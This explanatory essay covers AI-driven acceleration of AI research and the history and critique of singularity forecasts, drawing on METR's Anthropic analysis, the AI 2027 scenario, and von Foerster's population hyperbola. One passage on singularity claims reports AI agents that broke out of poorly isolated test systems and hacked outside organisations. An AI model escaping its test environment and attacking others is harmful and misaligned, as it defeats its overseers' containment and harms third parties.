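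That allowance would understate the change if Anthropic's old trend also included gains from unusually large runs, because it removes them only from the recent figures. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied instead that the scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly always got a figure close to 2. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size remains uncertain.

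The exact size of the acceleration matters under Anthropic's own rules, in which the company had promised stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August it did not believe its research had reached that speed. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but the confidence interval was so wide that nobody could tell from test scores alone whether the true figure was above or below 2. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the threshold, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

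### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, collected several other estimates that are much lower, and METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about the value of their work.

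| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A METR study | Work on coding tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | Research labour at AI companies | 1.7 times |
| METR's survey, March 2026 | Value of technical workers' output | 2 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Employees' own productivity | 4 times |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | Employees' own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

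The lowest figure is probably too low, because METR thought people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The survey figure may be too high. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's surveys for their small samples, wording and coarse answer options. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating any of it, which is roughly what METR later found.

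Even if the answers were accurate, progress might only double. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the work as a whole would go twice as fast. A shortage of compute for experiments would reduce the speedup further. Someone who runs ten ideas past Claude in a morning may also count all ten as extra output, even though nobody would have pursued the seven least promising without AI.

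Thomas Kwa of METR reached a higher estimate based on an eightfold increase in the amount of code at Anthropic. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. One of these assumptions is that code and other work each have a fixed weight in determining research output. If code has a weight of one-third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which may not be true. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

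### How much AI does by itself

Whether the loop can grow stronger depends on how much research AI can do without a person guiding it. In a September post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and "leading" research is harder to define than finishing a task. The increase is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but the 26% is only a rough estimate. METR was told that the research still advanced mainly through AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

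OpenAI's figures for tasks that its agents completed alone also rose sharply between March and October. Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in his September essay asking where the intelligence explosion was, but he wrote before the latest figures came out. The two sets of results may also measure different things, because a company can hand over more work as its staff learn to use agents, even if new models score no better on a fixed set of problems. Over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI counted as successes still needed a person to step in.

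An independent test suggests that people are still needed for the parts of AI research other than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

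The test included only two cases, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's attempt at their question. Anthropic's unreleased models are also newer than those tested. But the result fits what METR heard inside the company. The agents could carry out a project but did not yet have the judgement to produce research that experts would accept. This lack of judgement is less of an obstacle if Patel is right that AI companies mostly need to find out which recipe works best than if progress depends on choosing the right question.

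### Was there a jump?

The most striking candidate for abrupt progress is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

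GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that presents the games to a model and manages what it remembers. This harness had memory features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models because it comes from the same standard harness for every company. The 37-point difference shows how much a model can gain from the software around it, so plotting the two scores as progress over time would be misleading.

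Even the comparable scores rose less abruptly than it appears. The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index predicts that a steadily improving model's score will stay close to zero at first, then rise quickly and finally level off. If the ARC-AGI-3 scores are treated as chances of success, the odds rose from about 1 in 200 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three scores from two companies cannot establish a trend, but they fit the pattern that steady, though very fast, improvement would produce on this kind of test. AI Impacts would not have counted the rise as a clear jump in any case, because a new benchmark has no earlier trend to compare it with.

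Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the AECI, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model came about five months early. The next public release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the trend, though it was weaker than Mythos and did not advance the frontier. Five months is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a substantial jump. That standard suits ships and bridges better than AI, where a year's lead could decide a race, but nothing in these scores resembles the overnight leap in early descriptions of a hard takeoff.

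### Why twice as fast is not yet a loop

If a new tool doubles a company's research pace once, the company makes two years' worth of progress every year, or six in three years. If a second company gets the same tool but each year's progress doubles its pace again, it makes two years' worth of progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third, or fourteen in total. The two companies look the same after one year, which is about how much data METR had since the change.

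The doubling could also be one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, which stall once AI has sped up the parts of the work it is good at. That fits Anthropic fairly well, since much of what AI has taken over there is writing code. For the acceleration to continue, AI would also have to take over choosing and interpreting experiments, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test fell short at that kind of work.

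METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute was still growing, and the old pace had depended on that growth. Even the doubled pace might slow if no more chips were added. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from the summer, about 9% per ECI point against a threshold of 15%, concerned acceleration without such growth, and METR's report does not replace it.

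Anthropic's speedup counts against the view that harder ideas or scarce compute would cancel the benefits of AI assistance at this early stage, even if Ord's estimate of 1.4 is closer to the truth than METR's 2. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of the report. METR saw signs that some of the growth rates inside Anthropic were still rising. A second doubling within the coming year, with no matching increase in compute or staff, would be much harder to explain without a strengthening feedback loop.

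## Predicted dates and how they have fared

People have predicted dates for the singularity, and for the machines that might cause it, since the 1960s. Enough of those dates have passed to compare them with what happened. In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

### The record so far

In 1965, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The same year, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Moravec estimated in 1988 how much computing power a human mind needs and expected supercomputers to reach human-level intelligence by 2010. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity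 Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and in 2024 he stood by both dates.

AI companies now make such forecasts too. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

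The oldest forecast in the table, by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, was about population. The table includes it because it used the same mathematics as many later forecasts of a singularity.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Method | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Hyperbola fitted to past population | Wrong |
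| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Judgement | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Judgement | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level supercomputers | By 2010 | Trend in computing power | Wrong; he moved it to 2040 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Mainly the trend in hardware | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Trend in the price of computing | Open |
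| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Trend in the price of computing | Open |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Company's expectation | Nearly due |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 | Detailed scenario | Open |

Every forecast of machine intelligence whose date has passed was too early. Moravec's is the most informative failure, because supercomputers passed the computing power he thought necessary well before 2010, but the intelligence he expected did not follow. Vinge and Kurzweil also relied heavily on hardware, so their dates can hold only if someone finds the right software in time.

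### The formula that reached infinity

Von Foerster and his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published their forecast in *Science*. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), they collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying when they get crowded, but the three argued that people cooperate better as their numbers grow, so a larger population grows faster.

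Von Foerster's team therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the population N:

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Here a is a constant, and k controls how strongly population speeds up its own growth. The data gave a k of 0.99, which makes the percentage almost exactly proportional to population. The solution is a hyperbola:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The team gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and the formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. They also calculated what earlier observers could have predicted with the same formula. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of their date and Napoleon within 30, which made the forecast seem to be getting more accurate over time.

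The next table compares the formula with recorded population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For thirty years after publication, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby, who studied von Foerster's work, published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* also finds population ahead of the formula at the halfway point.

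Writers disagree about when population left the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* around 2000. Most of the disagreement disappears once the growth rate is separated from the size of the population. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after the forecast came out. To stay on the curve, growth had to reach about 1.9% a year in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990, but it was about 1.8% in both years. Growth therefore fell behind in the 1970s. The population was still above the curve then, so its size did not fall below the curve until about 1993, and the gap was obvious by 2000.

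A forecaster who watched only the total would have thought the formula was doing well for some thirty years after growth had peaked, but would have noticed the failure much sooner by watching the growth rate. Similarly, a stall in AI progress should appear in the interval between improvements before it appears in the level of ability.

### What the population curve teaches

A good fit to past data does not establish the date of a singularity, because curves with different dates can also fit. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. Fitting each date took only a small change in the exponent, from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that even a date near 2100 fits reasonably well.

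The curve can also change. Yakovenko found that until about 1700 population followed a slower curve, which would have reached infinity in 3130. The Industrial Revolution then put it on a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, but population left that curve after 2000. Extending the trend in 1700 would therefore have given a date eleven centuries later than the newer curve did, and the event predicted by extending it in 1960 never came. Yakovenko's replacement curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. Popular Science put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, already above that peak, so this curve has failed too unless the discrepancy comes from the data.

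Hyperbolas are least reliable near their singularity, which is the part of the curve that made von Foerster's formula famous. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the formula from a more general equation by replacing e^x with 1 + x, where x grows with population. The two differ by less than 1% when x is 0.1, but when x is 3, e^x is about 20 and 1 + x is 4. The simplification therefore works for most of history but breaks down as the formula approaches infinity.

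Von Foerster had also chosen the shape of the curve before he looked at the data. With any positive k, the formula goes to infinity on some date, so the 24 estimates could affect only the date. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) reports a more general argument from Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, that how people build a model determines in advance which results it can give. He adds that alarming population forecasts of that period did harm by encouraging forced sterilisation in South Asia and making food aid depend on birth control.

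It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the date. It fell on his birthday, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. The historian MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in print.

*1960* (Alexander, 2019) attributes the population curve to a loop in which more people invent more technology and more technology feeds more people. The curve stopped holding when richer families chose to have fewer children, so that more technology no longer led to more people. Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop, because a company can spend money to create artificial researchers without waiting for children to grow up. He calls the essay very speculative. If he is right, extending a hyperbola through AI's progress assumes that no link in the new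 loop will break, and past data cannot show whether that assumption will hold.

### What the current forecasts define

Published predictions for the arrival of human-level AI now range from 2027 to the next century. Much of the spread arises because forecasters are predicting different events.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave the AI Futures Project's latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. They expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

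Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has them predict when AI will pass two sets of tests. For "weakly general AI", one system must do well in a short typed conversation and on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous sentences, and learn an old video game quickly. For the "first general AI system", it must also withstand long questioning by experts and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

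In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when people could build machines that do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

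| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Automated researchers replace the best human ones | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at all desk work | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
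| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100. The panel gave a median 80% chance that most of its members would agree it had arrived by then, so a date that allowed for the other 20% would be later.

The AI Impacts results are a reason to be wary of relying on surveys. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the researchers predicted the second ability would come 69 years after the first. Their date for the first had also moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The answers show that many researchers consider such machines possible this century, but the answers are too sensitive to wording and recent news to be much help in predicting the decade.

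Different definitions explain only part of the gap between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about something close to AI that automates all white-collar work. AI Futures gives such AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028, some twenty years before the panel's medians. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, but six months of news is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The two groups disagree about how quickly AI that speeds up research would turn into AI that can do everything else.

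None of these questions is directly about an intelligence explosion. In an earlier survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, while 50% thought it was unlikely to be.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the easiest forecast to grade because it gave details month by month. In its scenario, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He accepts that so much detail makes a story less likely to come true as told, but thinks specific hypotheses are still worth having.

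In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions about what AI would be like were on track. At that pace, human-level AI would arrive about 41 months after publication instead of the predicted 27, in the autumn of 2028.

Their forecasts have since moved in both directions:

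- In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, partly because the new model gave AI less credit for speeding up research before it could do all the coding.
- In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in press reports of this change.
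- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, the team's dates hardly changed.
- In November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

The August update changed the forecasting method. The team had been estimating when METR's time horizon would reach the level needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the weaknesses of this method "huge". Nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen. The team now prefers to track how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI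 makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and successive doublings of that gain make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. This forecast depends on estimates of productivity, and those given by staff at the same companies range from slightly above 1 to about 12 times the level without AI.

The November revision rests largely on METR's report. Using METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But if Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2-fold, below the 1.5-fold that the scenario attributes to its first research agent. Progress on the scenario's most important quantity may therefore be ahead of schedule or behind it, depending on where in METR's range the true figure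 lies. On the broader set of measures, progress was behind the scenario when its authors last graded them.

Zvi, who follows these forecasts closely and also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against expecting superintelligence that year, and equally against any plan that would fail if it arrived then.

### Claims that the singularity has arrived

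In July 2026 Altman and Elon Musk both claimed that the singularity had begun. Altman said that "we are now in the singularity", though he described the change as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside organisations and solved open problems in mathematics. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said only that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity.

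Altman and Musk are wrong by Good's definition, which requires an ultraintelligent machine to surpass every person in *all* intellectual activities. OpenAI's own agents complete only about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even *AI #196*, which praises AI's recent proofs, calls the same systems "remarkably bad" at writing. Live Science quotes Marcus calling the idea "laughable". He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks to test whether machines can match the best human experts, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

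Vinge's definition requires a superhuman mind and a world to which the old models no longer apply. AI is superhuman at some kinds of mathematics, but superhuman ability in one field would not have satisfied him, and economists can still forecast next year's output with ordinary methods. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* defines the singularity as the year in which the machine intelligence created is a billion times as great as all human intelligence when he wrote the book, and nobody claims that this has happened.

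Musk's examples are also weaker than they sound. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-ins showed the test systems were poorly isolated, and that bank regulators and health services isolate systems properly. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not how they found and exploited the weaknesses. That took real skill, though skill at hacking is far short of a singularity.

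The claim is easier to defend under the loosest definition, that technology is speeding up its own development. METR's evidence supports that for at least one company. But engineers have always used tools to make better tools, as Crowcroft observes, so by this standard the singularity could have begun with flint axes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out, as Altman did in 2025, that an exponential curve looks steep ahead from any point on it. The feeling that the singularity is happening now is therefore no evidence that it is, which weakens Altman's claim of 2026.

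Hassabis's version fits the evidence better, because we would expect early signs of a feedback loop at the start. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because only later events can show whether those signs were the start of a singularity. Seth thinks we could identify the singularity only in hindsight.

### Objections to naming a date

In 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly suggested that wishful thinking influences the dates people predict for the singularity. His "Maes–Garreau law" holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's expected lifetime. Pattie Maes of MIT had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers expected this to become possible around the end of their own lives, and the journalist Joel Garreau had made a similar observation.

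Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a larger collection and compared each date with the life expectancy of the person who made it. The dates did not cluster around the end of the forecasters' expected lifetimes. However, more than a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years after the forecaster made them, which supports an old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Such a date is near enough to seem important, but nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it.

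The law fits some predictions better than others. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, though he hopes medicine will keep him alive. Von Foerster set doomsday on what would be his 115th birthday. Forecasters who want a date to be right may still be right. The law covers hopeful predictions, so it hardly applies to the forecasters at AI Futures, who dread the event they predict.

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date on other grounds in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level AI would need a deep scientific understanding of the mind, and that progress slows because the brain turns out to be more complicated as researchers learn more about it. They called this the complexity brake and thought that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

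Kurzweil replied within days. He argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that much of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeated patterns and learning. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one standard planning problem, with hardware contributing a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

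Fifteen years later, Kurzweil's argument about brains has held up better. Developers built language models without a detailed theory of the mind, by training a fairly short program on an enormous amount of data. Allen and Greaves were right more generally that many fields need more and more research for each advance. That makes a predicted date uncertain but doesn't show that it is too early, since AI may do the extra research.

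Kurzweil plotted important events, from the origin of life to the computer, and found that the intervals between them shrink steadily towards the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves and who supplied part of the data, objected that the choice of milestones was subjective. People know far more about the recent past and find it more important, so nearly any list of great events will get denser towards the present. Kurzweil answered that he had combined fifteen separate lists, including ones from encyclopaedias and museums, and got the same pattern from all of them. Combining lists protects against one compiler's taste, but all the compilers lived in the present, so they share the bias towards recent events.

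Modis's other objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Real growth follows S-curves, and the lower part of an S-curve looks exponential. When growth has reached 10% of its eventual ceiling, its percentage rate is still 90% of its initial rate, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. At the halfway point, extending the early exponential would give twice the true value. Modis concluded that Kurzweil had mistaken the first half of an S-curve for an endless rise.

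Kurzweil replies with his law of accelerating returns, under which a new method takes over as each old one levels off. More importantly, a ceiling prevents a singularity only if it is low enough. Modis is right that the early data cannot show where the ceiling is, but this means that neither side knows.

### Forecasters who were too slow

The early AI forecasts in the first table expected progress too soon, whereas recent forecasts of specific achievements have mostly expected it too late. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 13% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent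 record on other questions, gave it a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025. The institute says that its current experts also appear to be substantially underestimating progress.

Even people known for expecting fast progress have sometimes underestimated it. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) anticipated much of the language-model boom, but the errors that Astral Codex Ten lists include two dates that were too late. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to limit chip exports in 2024, and both happened in 2022. Scott Alexander, who wrote that favourable assessment, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo had also given only about a 4% chance to the speed-up that occurred at Anthropic in 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected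 AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The two kinds of error are compatible. Simon, Good and Moravec were predicting complete human-level intelligence, which requires a machine to have no important weakness. Later forecasters were predicting scores on particular tests, and companies can fund and train for whatever a test measures. AI can therefore improve faster than forecast on one test after another and still take longer than forecast to match people at everything. AI research may be more like those tests than like everything people do. If so, forecasts of automated research are more likely to be too late than forecasts of a machine that can do any human job.

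## Criticism of the singularity as a promised utopia

People argue about the date of the singularity partly because some of them expect it to save their lives. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn recounts Kurzweil's promises that people will transfer their minds to computers and live forever, that their bodies will become immune to disease and ageing, and that humanity will turn the Earth into a paradise before moving on to other planets.

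The heads of AI companies promise abundance sooner. Altman expects it in the 2030s. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described it in the most detail, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guesses they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Medicine could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150. In what he calls a dream scenario, the economies of poor countries would also grow by 20% a year.

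Early accounts of the singularity allowed for disaster. Good's hopes depended on people keeping the machine under control, and Vinge counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible outcomes. An intelligence explosion could end badly, and many of the cures Amodei hopes for could arrive without one. Criticism of the utopia therefore does not necessarily weaken the case for the feedback loop.

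### The comparison with religion

Critics call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven in the last days. The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) found in *Apocalyptic AI* that popular books about robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies.

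In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the alienation comes from the biological mind, which learns slowly and then dies. Geraci and Robinson add that these writers divide the world into mind and body, or software and hardware. Their heaven is a realm of computation, the "Mind Fire", in which AI systems live alongside people who have escaped mortality.

The parallel is close for Moravec and Kurzweil but poor for many others who take the singularity seriously. Good's paper does not promise anyone a new body. Economists who estimate whether AI research can keep accelerating itself measure returns to research, and their equations apply equally well if the result is a catastrophe.

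A prediction can closely resemble apocalyptic prophecy and still be true. Geraci argues in *Engineering Prophecies* that the resemblance should at least make us doubtful, because no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. He also gives Kurzweil and Moravec's answer, that they can point to actual technological achievements. This answer is good where the achievements bear on the prediction. Researchers can measure whether AI is getting better at research, whereas ancient prophets could not measure how close the end was. Cheaper computing, however, is hardly evidence that people will live forever.

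If people enjoy apocalyptic stories, they will tell stories about the singularity whether or not it is likely, so the popularity of these stories is little evidence for it. People's enjoyment of them is not evidence against it either. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) applies Geraci's ideas to warnings of doom as well as to dreams of paradise. Those ideas also fit forecasts of nuclear war, so they are little help in deciding which forecasts to believe. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) more usefully separates scientific hypotheses about the singularity from "pulp" versions, which he does not consider scientific at all.

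The comparison is more useful as a warning about how believers behave. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) complained that his colleagues tolerated bad software because they lived for an imagined future. He also thought they shared a belief in historical predestination with some of the worst ideologies. We can check for such habits by looking at what people do when a prediction fails. Unlike a sect that keeps postponing the end of the world, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own scenario in public and have moved their dates both later and earlier.

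Amodei shares some of this worry. He dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thinks it is dangerous to treat practical technological goals as religious ones. But he ends his essay by calling its vision "a thing of transcendent beauty".

### Hope for personal survival

Someone who is afraid of dying has a motive to believe that a cure is close. The Maes–Garreau law, which did not hold up when tested, concerns only the effect of this motive on the dates people predict. Hope could also affect whether people believe in the singularity at all.

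Guessing at motives is unreliable, as one of Lanier's guesses shows. He wondered whether Alan Turing, during the hormone treatment that followed his conviction for homosexuality, had argued for thinking machines as an escape from sexuality and mortality. But Turing published his best-known defence of them in 1950, about two years before the treatment began.

A better test for wishful thinking is whether the evidence gets weaker as the promise gets more personal, and in Amodei's essay it does. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". But he acknowledges that much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, which does nothing to slow ageing. He also mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. If drugs raised human life expectancy by the same proportion, it would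 rise from 75 to between 94 and 112, well short of 150. His hope that most people alive today could then live as long as they liked depends on further advances, and he says there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

Living on as software also assumes that a person is only a pattern of information, which Lanier rejects. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important. This makes Kurzweil's promise harder to check, because a copy that behaves exactly like its original might have no experiences, or might be a new person with the original's memories. No test of the copy's behaviour could rule out either possibility. Amodei thinks uploading minds is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not in the 5 to 10 years he considers.

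Hope for survival cannot explain why so many people both expect a singularity and dread it. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, for example, would be delighted to be wrong. Amodei fears the same kind of AI that he hopes for. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI word for word to specify which systems could endanger civilisation.

Money is another possible motive. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who predict that it will solve every problem. Warnings can make a product sound impressive, but Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research and an international treaty that would allow military strikes to enforce it. These measures would ruin the companies whose interests he supposedly serves. Sceptics also have motives, and other people can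 check a biased person's forecast against the evidence.

### Who owns the machines

Lanier's political objection does not depend on whether the promised technologies work. He accepted for the sake of argument that everyone would benefit, but noted that the richest might gain faster. If the wealth of AI companies' owners grows by 20% a year and everyone else's by 3%, the ratio of the owners' wealth to everyone else's will be 4.6 times as large after ten years and 21 times as large after twenty.

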